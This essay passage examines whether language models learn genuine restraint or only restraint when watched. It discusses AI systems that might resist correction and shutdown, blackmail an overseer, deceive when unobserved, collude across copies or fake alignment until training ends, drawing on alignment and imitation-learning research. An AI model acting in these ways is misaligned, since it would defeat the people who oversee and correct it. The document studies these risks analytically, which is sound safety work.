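The evidence comes from visitors' reports on recent peoples, so it can't show directly how people lived 50,000 years ago. Some foragers were also far from equal. On the Pacific coast of North America, chiefs held slaves and controlled rich fisheries whose catch people could dry and store. This exception fits Boehm's argument quite well, because a man with stores and followers is much harder to shame or abandon.

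Boehm later proposed, in *Moral Origins* (2012), that generations of such punishment helped to produce the human conscience, because people who could control themselves avoided the worst of it. If he is right, inner restraint and outside enforcement are harder to separate than the experiments suggest. Conscience would be partly a product of equality, but people would keep it even in situations where they have no equals. It might also apply mainly to members of one's own band.

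### What power does to its holders

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is the most famous evidence that power corrupts, but it is also some of the weakest. Philip Zimbardo assigned students to play guards and prisoners, and ended the study after six days because some of the guards had become abusive. Thibault Le Texier later found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners, so the students were partly doing what they thought the study required (*Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, 2019).

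Research on milder effects of power has also had problems with replication and method. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that 42 people who briefly held expansive or cramped postures differed afterwards in their hormones and willingness to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test in 2015 with 200 people. Those in expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking did not change. Carney later said she no longer believed the effect was real. Many other experiments ask people to write about a time when they had power and then measure their behaviour, without giving them actual power over anyone. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the prosocial and antisocial effects of power, warns of pitfalls in how researchers create and measure it.

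Samuel Bendahan and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015) by giving people real control over money. Leaders decided what they and their followers would earn, and could raise their own pay in ways that reduced the group's total. In a first study of 478 people, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options. A second study, of 240 people, followed leaders over several decisions. Those who scored higher on honesty took less at first, but their honesty did not keep them from taking more as the game went on.

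Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They found that power went with greater self-interest only among people who did not see being moral as central to who they were. Bendahan's result seems to me more worrying for anyone who hopes that good character will last as power grows, but neither study gave anyone the kind of power a minister has, let alone a dictator. The safest reading is that power loosens restraint in some people and that its average effect is uncertain.

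### Power over others or freedom from them

People who seek power may want independence rather than control over others. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes power as influence over other people from power as autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. Across nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, people wanted power more when they experienced it as autonomy, but not when they experienced it as influence. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied their desire for power.

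*Power and Choice* treats power and choice as two ways to satisfy a single need for control. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* reports that people with plenty of choice strive less for power. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel found that most participants valued the right to decide because they disliked interference, not because they enjoyed power over others.

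This would be a real case of satiation, since a person can have enough autonomy and stop seeking power. But seeking power may be a poor way to get autonomy. Leach, Weick and Lammers, in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, found that people with unusually high influence over others did not have unusually high autonomy. A minister who has influence but little control over her own schedule might conclude that she needs a higher office.

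Some people enjoy power over others and will pay for it. In an experiment in *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017), two players would each receive $12.30 unless one paid a fee to set the other's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Players who had paid then chose directly between the outcome they had just bought and $12.30 each. Someone who cared about the outcome should have bought it again. About 36 per cent of players showed a taste for power itself, including 28 per cent who had no apparent interest in what the other person received. Almost no players showed a taste for power alone in two further tests, one in which a computer picked the amount at random and one in which the recipient was a charity.

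Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, recruited 1,800 people in six countries. For each participant, they found two ways of dividing money between strangers that she liked equally, then asked what she would pay to choose between them herself. Of the 1,514 people for whom the method worked, 41.4 per cent would pay to keep the choice, 39.8 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid it. Those who valued the choice more also put less weight on equality and viewed authoritarian government more favourably.

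People can enjoy power without abusing it. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let people spend up to $2 on the ability to change a partner's earnings. She classed 28 per cent as benevolent, because they never lowered those earnings, and 10 per cent as malevolent, because they never raised them. The largest group, 37 per cent, sometimes raised them and sometimes lowered them, and the remaining 24 per cent bought power at most once. Many participants spent just as much to control points that were worth nothing, which suggests that some of them simply liked having something to decide.

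These results are compatible with those of Lammers and colleagues, because the economists fixed the buyer's own position and the purchase therefore could not increase the buyer's autonomy. Most people seem to want power mainly for independence, and a large minority also like deciding what happens to others. If a language model picked up the more common motive, it might not seek to rule people but still object to their control. Independence is a modest aim for a citizen, but an AI system that pursued it would resist correction and shutdown.

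### Restraint without equals

Some human restraint is clearly internal. About a third of dictator-game players gave money to strangers who would never know where it came from, and most of List's players did not take another person's earnings. But the same students went from giving almost nothing to giving almost everything when the experiment changed who could retaliate, a far larger effect than conscience had alone. Much of the apparent moderation in ordinary life probably depends on other people being about as strong as we are and able to combine against us.

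An AI system that could outmanoeuvre everyone around it would lack that check, so what it had learned from people who live under the check might not apply. It would be in the position of a ruler. The written record includes Caligula, Stalin and many lesser tyrants, as well as citizens who queued, paid their taxes and returned lost wallets. A model that learned to predict all of them could learn that people restrain themselves, or the more accurate rule that they do so less reliably when nobody can stop them.

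The record also includes exceptions. Livy tells how Cincinnatus, given absolute power over Rome in an emergency, defeated the enemy, resigned on the sixteenth day and went home to his farm. Romans told the story for centuries, partly because so few men in his position had done the same.

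## Copying restrained behaviour or copying the reasons for it

A treasurer who has never stolen from her club may be honest, or she may be afraid of the auditor, and her accounts look the same either way. A language model trained on text about many people like her can predict their restraint accurately and still be wrong about what produces it. The error would show only in situations that the text doesn't cover.

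### Three rules that fit the same record

At least three rules would explain why club treasurers rarely steal from their clubs. The habit rule is that people do not steal club money. The consequences rule is that they do not steal it when they would suffer for it. The shame rule is that they do not steal it because they would be ashamed even if nobody saw.

In this invented example, a country has 10,000 club treasurers, each of whom could steal $20,000. Auditors check 9,000 of the clubs and never visit the other 1,000. In a typical year, 90 of the audited treasurers (1 per cent) and 80 of the unaudited ones (8 per cent) steal, which is 1.7 per cent of all treasurers.

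A model that had learned the habit rule would predict a theft rate of 1.7 per cent everywhere, and so 17 thefts in the unaudited clubs, where there are actually 80. Pretraining corrects errors like this, so if the text usually mentions whether a club has an auditor, a capable model will learn that the theft rate depends on it and stop using the habit rule.

The cost rule and the shame rule can both fit the figures exactly. Suppose getting caught would cost a treasurer the equivalent of $400,000 in wages, friends and freedom. Stealing $20,000 then pays only if she thinks the chance of getting caught is below 5 per cent. Even without an auditor, bank statements or a suspicious secretary could expose the theft, so 92 per cent of the unaudited treasurers might put the chance above 5 per cent and leave the money alone out of self-interest. Alternatively, 92 per cent of all treasurers might be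 too ashamed to steal, while the other 8 per cent feel no shame but mostly leave the money alone when an auditor is coming.

These explanations come apart once nobody can catch the thief. The table shows the share of treasurers who would steal.

| Rule | Audited | Not audited | No chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Cost | 1% | 8% | 100% |
| Shame | 1% | 8% | 8% |

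Real people are probably a mixture, since some dictators in the anonymous games gave money away and most did not. A model that learned the mixture would predict a figure between 8 and 100 per cent in the last column, and the record of the 10,000 clubs would not narrow that range.

Text contains people's reasons as well as their actions. Treasurers write memoirs, and novelists describe temptation from the inside. But a treasurer who didn't steal for fear of being caught would rather be remembered as honest, and so would write the same thing as an honest treasurer, that they could never have lived with themselves. There are also stories about people who can become invisible, but the writers were guessing how people would act if they couldn't be caught.

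### An actor that nobody can punish

Now suppose an AI agent keeps the accounts. Prison and disgrace deter people because people have something to lose. A developer can retrain the agent or switch it off, but that prospect deters the agent only if it sees either one as a loss, which would also give it a reason to resist. If the agent has learned the cost rule and expects to lose nothing, it belongs in the last column of the table.

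An agent that doesn't age has longer to enjoy anything it takes, but also longer to suffer from a bad reputation, so the cost rule might make it more careful than a person at first. But it could also wait thirty years for the one year without an auditor. In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a pessimist called Doomimir points out that a con man may repay a $5 loan only because he hopes to borrow more. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the shame rule.

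In the example, 1 per cent is the share of people who steal, and most people are honest every year. A model could reproduce that figure by consistently acting as one honest character. But it could also treat each opportunity as a one-in-a-hundred chance of stealing. With one opportunity a month, it would then have a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least once in ten years, and a thousand such copies would commit about ten thefts a month.

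Punishment also works differently when an AI has copies. Switching off one copy does little to block its aims if 999 others share them, although a developer who catches one might retrain them all. If the club's auditor is another copy with the same aims, it may have no reason to report the theft.

The treasurer's shame doesn't depend on what anyone can do to her, so a system that had really learned the shame rule would leave the money alone whether it had one copy or a million. Whether a model could learn that rule depends partly on what shame is and how people acquire it.

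### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, proposes a mechanism that would make something like the shame rule true of most people. He treats the brain as learning from dozens of built-in rewards, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good, for example. One of these rewards is a drive he calls Approval Reward.

The reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If the other person seems pleased while dealing with you, you feel good, and if they seem upset, you feel bad. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including those where the other person is absent and you only imagine what they would think. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day.

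On this account, a treasurer alone with the cash box feels bad when she imagines taking the money because she also imagines how it would look to people she admires, even if she doesn't expect them to find out. The reward responds to her thoughts and plans as well as her actions, so it also affects which desires she wants to have. Byrnes says the desires people endorse in themselves are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds. He thinks this is why people take pride in following norms rather than merely putting up with them.

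He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules" and an underlying tendency to deceive. The robot loses no reward by breaking a rule unseen and gains none by keeping one, so the cost rule describes its situation better than the shame rule does. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says that "it's bad to lie" likewise becomes "it's bad to get caught lying" in systems that search for whatever maximises an objective.

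If the owner caught every violation during training, the robot's experience would fit both a rule against violations and a rule against getting caught. A character in Davis's dialogue mentions a game-playing agent that trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand edge. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. Honesty is harder to fix in the same way, because nobody can reward a robot for behaving well when nobody is watching. Its owner could stage situations in which the robot wrongly believes it is alone, but that works only until the robot learns to suspect a test.

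Sznycer (2017) found evidence in 16 nations that the pride people expect to feel about an act tracks how much their local audience would value it. This fits Byrnes's account, but it would also fit a more calculating pride that helps people choose acts likely to win respect. The brain circuit behind Approval Reward is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says nobody has worked out all the details.

Even if he is right, the Approval Reward drive only explains why people keep to the standards of those they look up to, whether those standards are good or bad. A treasurer whose friends admire a clever swindle could feel proud of committing one.

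Byrnes thinks language models show behaviour typical of Approval Reward, at least to some extent, because imitating humans has shaped them so heavily. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable and will break down as models get more powerful. Byrnes says "Beats me" about who is right, and stays out of the argument because he doesn't expect language models to become artificial general intelligence. He is much surer that agents that learn everything from reward will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

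*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that reward alone determines competent behaviour in brains, while imitation largely determines it in today's language models. If so, a person's sense of shame has a drive behind it that keeps reinforcing it throughout her life. A model has copied the behaviour that shame produces, but not necessarily the drive, so if later training pushed against that behaviour, there might be nothing to restore it.

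### Whether an actress has to feel ashamed

Doomimir, the pessimist in Davis's dialogue, compares a language model to an actress who can play a drunk without drinking, and for whom being drunk would make acting harder. He says a system can likewise predict what nice people do without being nice. His opponent, Simplicia, replies that a network trained to predict the answers in clock arithmetic, where 10 + 5 makes 3, ends up actually doing clock arithmetic. Doomimir thinks the comparison fails because being nice requires caring as well as know-how, while clock arithmetic requires only know-how.

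Simplicia's better reply is that safety depends on behaviour. If the actress stays in character all night, nobody needs to know whether she is drunk. Similarly, a model that declines to steal in every situation, watched or not, is as safe with the club's money as a treasurer who would be ashamed to steal. The model's feelings, if it has any, matter here only as evidence of how it would act in untested situations.

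Doomimir also argues that training selects for whatever earns a good rating. He says a system may need a model of a nice person to work out what raters like, but that model needn't control the system, any more than your beliefs about what your boss wants control you. Simplicia objects that this assumes a separate schemer who consults the nice person and then decides, but a language model isn't an agent that *has* a model. I find her objection convincing for a base model, which learned only to predict text, but less so for a system trained heavily on results, because that training could build the separate goal-seeking that Doomimir assumes.

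### Learning when people coerce

In the example so far, only auditors change people's behaviour. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models learn many other conditions that affect people's behaviour, including those under which people turn to threats.

Sornette and colleagues start from Alan Fiske's sorting of human relationships into four basic kinds: sharing freely within a group, deferring to authority, taking turns or returning favours, and trading at a price. Most text describes cooperation, because most everyday dealings are between people who will meet again and aren't in danger, so models are helpful by default. But the same text contains conquest, debt, sanctions and hard bargaining, where one side usually has far more power than the other, or very few ways out. According to Sornette and colleagues, a model learns both sorts of conduct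 along with the circumstances that go with each.

Blackmail is their main example. They describe it as a mixture of command and trade, because the blackmailer imposes terms as a superior would and sells silence. In their view it differs only in degree from an unequal treaty, a debt trap or a monopolist's take-it-or-leave-it offer. They argue that post-training on human ratings makes the cooperative patterns more prominent without removing the coercive ones. A model that holds damaging information about somebody who is about to shut it down is in a situation where people often resort to threats, and it may make threats too.

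This argument is about what the text contains, and Sornette and colleagues ran no experiments to test it. Their premise is hard to dispute, and it fits the evidence that power makes some people less restrained. But great inequality leads to coercion less reliably than they suggest. Newborn babies and patients under anaesthetic are almost completely helpless, and people usually treat them with care. Even the definition of authority they take from Fiske includes a duty to protect subordinates. People often threaten weak rivals and look after weak dependants. If a model had learned both patterns, its behaviour towards people much weaker than itself would depend on whether it classified them as rivals or dependants.

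Sornette and colleagues, who also say that language models do not reason morally, treat coercion in the text as just another effective strategy. But writers who describe blackmail mostly condemn it, and a model learns to predict the condemnation too. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the condemnation or the strategy will have more influence on an assistant under pressure.

### Personas with more ability than any human

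No text records how a restrained being of superhuman ability behaved, because no such being has existed. If an assistant's motives come from a persona learned from text, it is unclear what that persona should do once it can outwit everyone it deals with.

A model that becomes more capable than any human might go on acting like the decent professional it resembled before, as a treasurer would after becoming very good at arithmetic. But it might instead imitate characters whose abilities match its own, and the nearest ones are absolute rulers, gods and machines in science fiction. Byrnes points to a convention in fiction that more or less only villains get to make unconventional plans and display intelligence, while heroes win by doing what their friends would applaud. A model could learn from such stories that brilliance and ruthlessness go together. Fiction also has benevolent superintelligences,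 such as the Minds that look after people in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, but writers have had no real ones to base them on.

A more hopeful possibility is that a model has grasped goodness in a general way, as a child who understands addition can add numbers that appear in none of her schoolbooks. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, the AI researcher known as Davidad argues that leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good somewhere between the abilities of GPT-4 and those of Claude Opus 4.5. If he is right, the lack of examples matters much less. But a model could grasp goodness without acting on it, and the cost rule is also a general idea that extends easily to new situations.

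A thoroughly human persona could also behave unexpectedly, because its situation would not be human. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, made this point in a December 2025 talk. Ordinary people don't let others switch them off or rewrite their values, so a faithful copy of an ordinary person might not either. He also compared a jump in a model's ability to giving someone a drug that makes them more intelligent and changes their psychology. Even if you knew someone well enough to trust them with a dangerous job, you would not want them to take such a drug just before starting it.

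In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the system behind the persona may already be unlike the people it predicts, because predicting a piece of text can take more ability than writing it. For example, someone writing a web page that lists numbers followed by their prime factors can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model predicting the page from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to work out the factors, which for very large numbers is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, a scientist can observe the result of an experiment and report it, but a model has to predict the result from the rest of the paper.

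Yudkowsky also compares the model to an actress. He argues that an actress who knows you well enough to play you, mistakes included, is less prone to those mistakes than you are. So a model that convincingly plays a tired and easily satisfied official may have none of the official's limits. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models trained on human text ended up thinking as humans do.

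Yudkowsky's examples show only that prediction keeps rewarding extra ability past the human level, which even his critics in the comments accept. One critic objects that the argument is about the task a model trains on, while the title makes a claim about what the model is. Being able to factor large numbers also doesn't give a system any desire for power. Byrnes, who is not an optimist himself, calls the argument more pessimistic than his own view and rejects it. Yudkowsky's point does rule out the comforting assumption that a system playing human characters must be limited to human abilities.

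### A steady refusal

A model may not need human reasons for restraint. Carlsmith defends this view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AI systems a messy mix of strange drives. Carlsmith finds that plausible but denies that it guarantees disaster, because an AI's ultimate aims would have to be exactly right only if people meant to let it run the world. He thinks it may be enough for an assistant to consistently reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

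He means a refusal that applies to the action itself. Such an agent checks whether a payment would be theft and, if so, doesn't make it. It isn't trying to minimise the amount of theft in the world, or even the number of thefts it will commit over its lifetime. It would refuse to lie today even if refusing meant telling five lies later.

Refusing bad actions can still work when an AI's ideas are somewhat strange. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. This is dangerous only if the AI could do great harm in some of those cases and its behaviour there is harmful, not just peculiar. He contrasts recognising cats in photographs with drawing the most catlike picture possible. Refusing bad actions is more like recognising cats, for which a slightly wrong idea of a cat is good enough. An artist who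 pushed the same idea to the extreme might produce something no human would recognise.

This resembles the habit rule, which a good predictor would abandon because it ignores the difference that auditors make. But ignoring auditors is an advantage when the rule guides an agent's own conduct. An agent that never steals, and pays no attention to whether there is an auditor, is safer than one that understands exactly why people behave themselves. Pretraining alone is unlikely to produce such an agent, so developers would have to teach it to refuse in post-training and then check that it still refuses in situations they could not cover in training.

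Carlsmith concedes that some AI systems will have to pursue long-term results, and that a system doing so tends to find ways around whatever it refuses to do. One that won't lie may look for a way to gain power without lying. In the club, an agent that won't steal might persuade the members to vote it a large fee, or award a contract to a company it controls. Blocking any one route helps less when the agent has many others. Carlsmith notes that the classic argument for AI takeover would apply even to an AI that followed human moral ideals perfectly, since it would look for a way to take over without violating them.

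It is also hard to decide how strong the refusal should be. If an agent treats committing a theft as equivalent to losing $50,000, it won't steal the club's $20,000, but it could still steal a much larger pension fund. If its aversion to theft is unlimited, it might never pay another bill, because every payment has some tiny chance of being improper. Carlsmith thinks the aversion must have a finite weight, and so must be balanced against other considerations. The agent would also have to refuse to build a second agent that lacks the same scruples, since Omohundro expected his chess robot to get around its limits by building one.

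Carlsmith is more hopeful about moderately capable systems, partly because people can limit what those systems can do. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to produce the right refusals in AI systems smarter than humans, and that people should try very hard to avoid having to do so.

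## Mathematical results on pure imitation: when copying humans limits harm

An imitator is a system that predicts what a human would do in its situation and does that. If people almost never do some terrible thing, an accurate imitator will almost never do it either.

### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use this idea to argue that imitators are very unlikely to wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would be imitating humans very badly, and the error would be easy to spot, so training should correct it. By contrast, Cohen and Hutter see a real extinction risk in systems that developers reward for competence over the long term.

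In an online discussion of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a commenter called Matthew objected that there is "zero data" on what people would do if they could take control of humanity, because nobody has ever been able to. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he expected them to be weak. Another participant replied that someone with $10 million would not much want to risk it for $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Matthew answered that he expected at least a tenth of people to want $10 trillion without others' consent if they could get and keep it. The share of people who chose the top prize in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey fits his guess fairly well, although choosing that prize took nothing from anyone.

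Matthew's objection leaves little support for the idea that people would decline total control, but it doesn't damage the argument about extinction. Most people would reject extinction whether or not they had ever had the chance to cause it, and even tyrants usually want people to rule. Cohen and Hutter therefore have a better case against extinction than against tyranny, which they don't claim to rule out.

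### Six ways an imitator might go wrong

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator could cause extinction anyway. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that doing a task in the best possible way is a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore adopt it, and the best possible way to do almost anything starts with taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data rule this explanation out, because no human has ever worked like that. Even people trying to make ever smaller computer chips don't take over the world first. The reply is convincing for a system that has learned well. But a half-trained network might plan effectively before it has learned that people plan less thoroughly, which is a reason not to let it act until training has finished.

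In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a system comes to believe that its own recent actions are part of a story about a superintelligence, and it continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a good predictor wouldn't believe this unless somebody set up such a story on purpose. They add that human writers don't know how to take over the world, so the commands a novelist writes for a villain would fail to do so even if they were run on a real computer connected to the internet. This is a good answer about total control but not about smaller harms, since plenty of novelists could write a phishing email that works. The argument also holds only if the system is limited to human abilities.

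Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor weighing possible explanations of its data would include one in which intelligent beings somewhere else are broadcasting it. These beings could reproduce human behaviour perfectly for years, then insert a well-timed error that serves their interests. Because "intelligent beings pursuing their interests" is a short description, a predictor that favours short explanations might give this one significant weight. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would still have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing, and that it is simpler to suppose the data come directly from such a world. They are probably right, but nobody can measure the lengths of the descriptions they compare. Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will build.

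Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction involves deciding what to think about. In his view, the part of the system that makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and more resources would help with that goal, as with most others. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so it has no evidence that its choices affect the outside world. They add that its goal expires once the system has made its prediction. This reply works for a model that learns to predict fixed text, but less well for one rewarded for outcomes many steps later.

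In 2023 Yudkowsky added that a system able to simulate people planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. For example, a routine can work out which emails would get computers built without sending any. A predictor also needs to plan only as humans do, fairly well and a bit lazily. This is their most persuasive answer, provided the system acts only on its prediction of the human and not on other plans it works out along the way.

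The hardest argument to dismiss adapts 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Suppose a network contains an agent with its own goal, and the agent understands that training will change it if it predicts badly. It might imitate people faithfully until training ended and then pursue its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that an agent that exists to help with one prediction has no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next adjustment to the network. This is doubtful for language models, because their training text includes a great deal about how developers train and deploy them. Cohen and Hutter also argue that the agent's only job during training would be to approve whatever the imitating part of the network produced. That job takes no intelligence, so training should gradually put the agent's share of the network to better use. This reply is stronger, but they admit that it isn't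 conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

### An imitator that asks for help

None of this puts a number on smaller harms. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a more exact result about an imitator that asks the human when it is unsure. The imitator starts with many candidate models of the human, each with a weight for how plausible it is, and adjusts the weights as it watches the human act. At each step it keeps only the candidates with enough weight to take seriously. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of those candidates gives. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses what is left over to hand the decision to the human:

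$$\pi^{i}(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\alpha}_{h}}\pi'(a\mid h)\qquad\theta(h)=1-\sum_a \pi^{i}(a\mid h)$$

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, *a* is an action, Π is the set of candidates that the imitator treats as plausible, and θ is its chance of asking. A smaller α keeps more candidates in the set.

In the club treasurer example, suppose two candidates remain, the cost rule and the shame rule, and the treasurer has no chance of getting caught. The cost rule gives a 100 per cent chance of theft and the shame rule gives 8 per cent. The lowest probability for stealing is therefore 8 per cent and the lowest for leaving the money alone is zero, so the imitator steals 8 per cent of the time and defers to a human the other 92 per cent. If the shame rule is correct, the human will steal in 8 per cent of those cases, bringing the total to 15.4 per cent.

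For a single decision, the total can never be more than twice the human rate, as long as the true model is among the candidates. The imitator steals on its own no more often than the human would, and asking adds at most the human rate again. Over a long run, though, the doubling could repeat at every step. The theorem limits how far this can go. Let *p* be the chance that some bad event happens within *t* decisions if the human makes them all. The chance that it happens under the imitator, while the true model stays in the set, is at most

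$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}\qquad s=\frac{n}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where *n* is the number of available actions and *w* is the weight that the true model had at the start. The true model drops out of the set with a probability of at most α/*w*. In words, an event that is unlikely enough under the human stays unlikely under the imitator, and something the human would never do has a bound of zero.

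The bound is far too loose to give useful numbers for rare events, because *p* appears only inside logarithms. With two actions, *w* at 0.1 and α at 0.001, the formula gives a probability below 1 only if *p* is smaller than 1 divided by a number with more than 2,000 digits. The imitator may perform much better than the bound guarantees. In a simulation, Cohen and colleagues had an imitator recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations, the imitator queried the human about 490 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. They also proved that the imitator queries the human less and less often as it learns.

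Ordinary language models lack this safeguard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain that a standard Bayesian predictor averages over its candidates instead of taking the lowest figure. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to give some probability to acts the human would never commit, because it has too little information to rule them out. If the cost rule and the shame rule had equal weight, averaging would give a 54 per cent chance of theft. Nobody has yet trained a state-of-the-art language model in the more cautious way or found a practical method for doing so.

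A language model's probabilities for the next piece of text add up to 1, so no probability is reserved for stopping to ask a question. An assistant may still ask its user one, but it does so because a question is a likely continuation, not because several models of a human disagree. The small probabilities that averaging leaves matter more once developers train the system with rewards for results, since this training can increase them.

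### Taylor's quantilizer

A pure imitator is only as useful as the people it copies. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's design for a system that does better than people while staying close to what they do. Her quantilizer starts with the actions a human might take and how likely the human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they should serve its goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to the human probabilities. When *q* is 1, it is a pure imitator. As *q* shrinks, it approaches a system that always takes the highest-scoring action a human might conceivably take.

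Let γ(*a*) be the chance that the human takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the chance that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total human probability of *q*, so it divides each probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. It never takes any other action. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely, a result that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves in full, including for an action on the borderline. If *c*(*a*) is the harm an action does, which is never below zero, then multiplying by *c*(*a*) and adding up gives

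$$Q(a)\le\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the human level. Suppose one human fundraiser in a million would commit fraud, and fraud raises the most money. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000 of every million human plans, so it commits fraud one time in 10,000. With *q* at one in a million, it can only pick the fraud, and the bound on the probability of fraud rises to 1, which guarantees nothing.

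If fraud raised little money, it would fall outside the best 1 per cent and the quantilizer would never commit it. The worst case is when the harmful action is also one of the most effective, as instrumental convergence implies seizing power often is. The design helps with Omohundro's worry that a system might build a second agent that lacks the first one's limits, because a quantilizer would do that at most 1/*q* times as often as a human would. But the design also limits what the quantilizer can achieve. With *q* at 0.01, it typically does about as well as the best of a hundred human attempts.

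Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, with *q* at 0.01, but did somewhat worse in the other two.

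The bound covers only harm. A treasurer's risky investments might do the club some harm and some good that the system's goal leaves out. A quantilizer could multiply the harm and lose the good that offset it. Carey shows that the guarantee on overall performance disappears if such unstated benefits have no upper limit.

Repeated decisions cause a further problem. Suppose a theft takes three steps, and only one in a hundred people who reach each step would take it, so that one in a million completes the theft. A quantilizer that treats each step as a separate decision, with *q* at 0.01, can make each step up to a hundred times as likely. If it ranks each step above the alternatives, it is certain to complete the theft. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. The theft violates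 this assumption because its steps do harm only in combination.

### A billion decisions

A rate of one in a million sounds reassuring, but over a billion decisions it means about a thousand harmful events. With *q* at 0.01, the limit rises to 100,000. People making the same billion decisions would also do harm about a thousand times, so scale alone doesn't make a perfect imitator worse than the people it replaces. It does make testing much harder. If each decision carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* decisions is

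$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each decision, a thousand tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance of showing a failure, while a million decisions have a 63 per cent chance of producing one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that, in practice, much of the risk often comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to set off bad behaviour. They estimated how likely each request in a small test was to do so, then extrapolated from the highest values. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method also worked for power-seeking actions. A developer can therefore learn something about failures that no test has yet produced, but going from a thousand tests to a billion decisions is a much longer extrapolation.

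Copies of one model also tend to fail together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. They calculated how many independent forecasters *N* copies were worth:

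$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

When the correlation ρ between copies' errors is 0.70, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than 1.43. Markets of 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy. Errors from different models were less correlated, at about 0.40.

These were mistakes about facts, so they are only indirect evidence about theft or violence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also warns that models can agree simply because some questions are hard for everyone. People would get those questions wrong together too, so 0.70 probably overstates the difference between a crowd of copies and a crowd of people.

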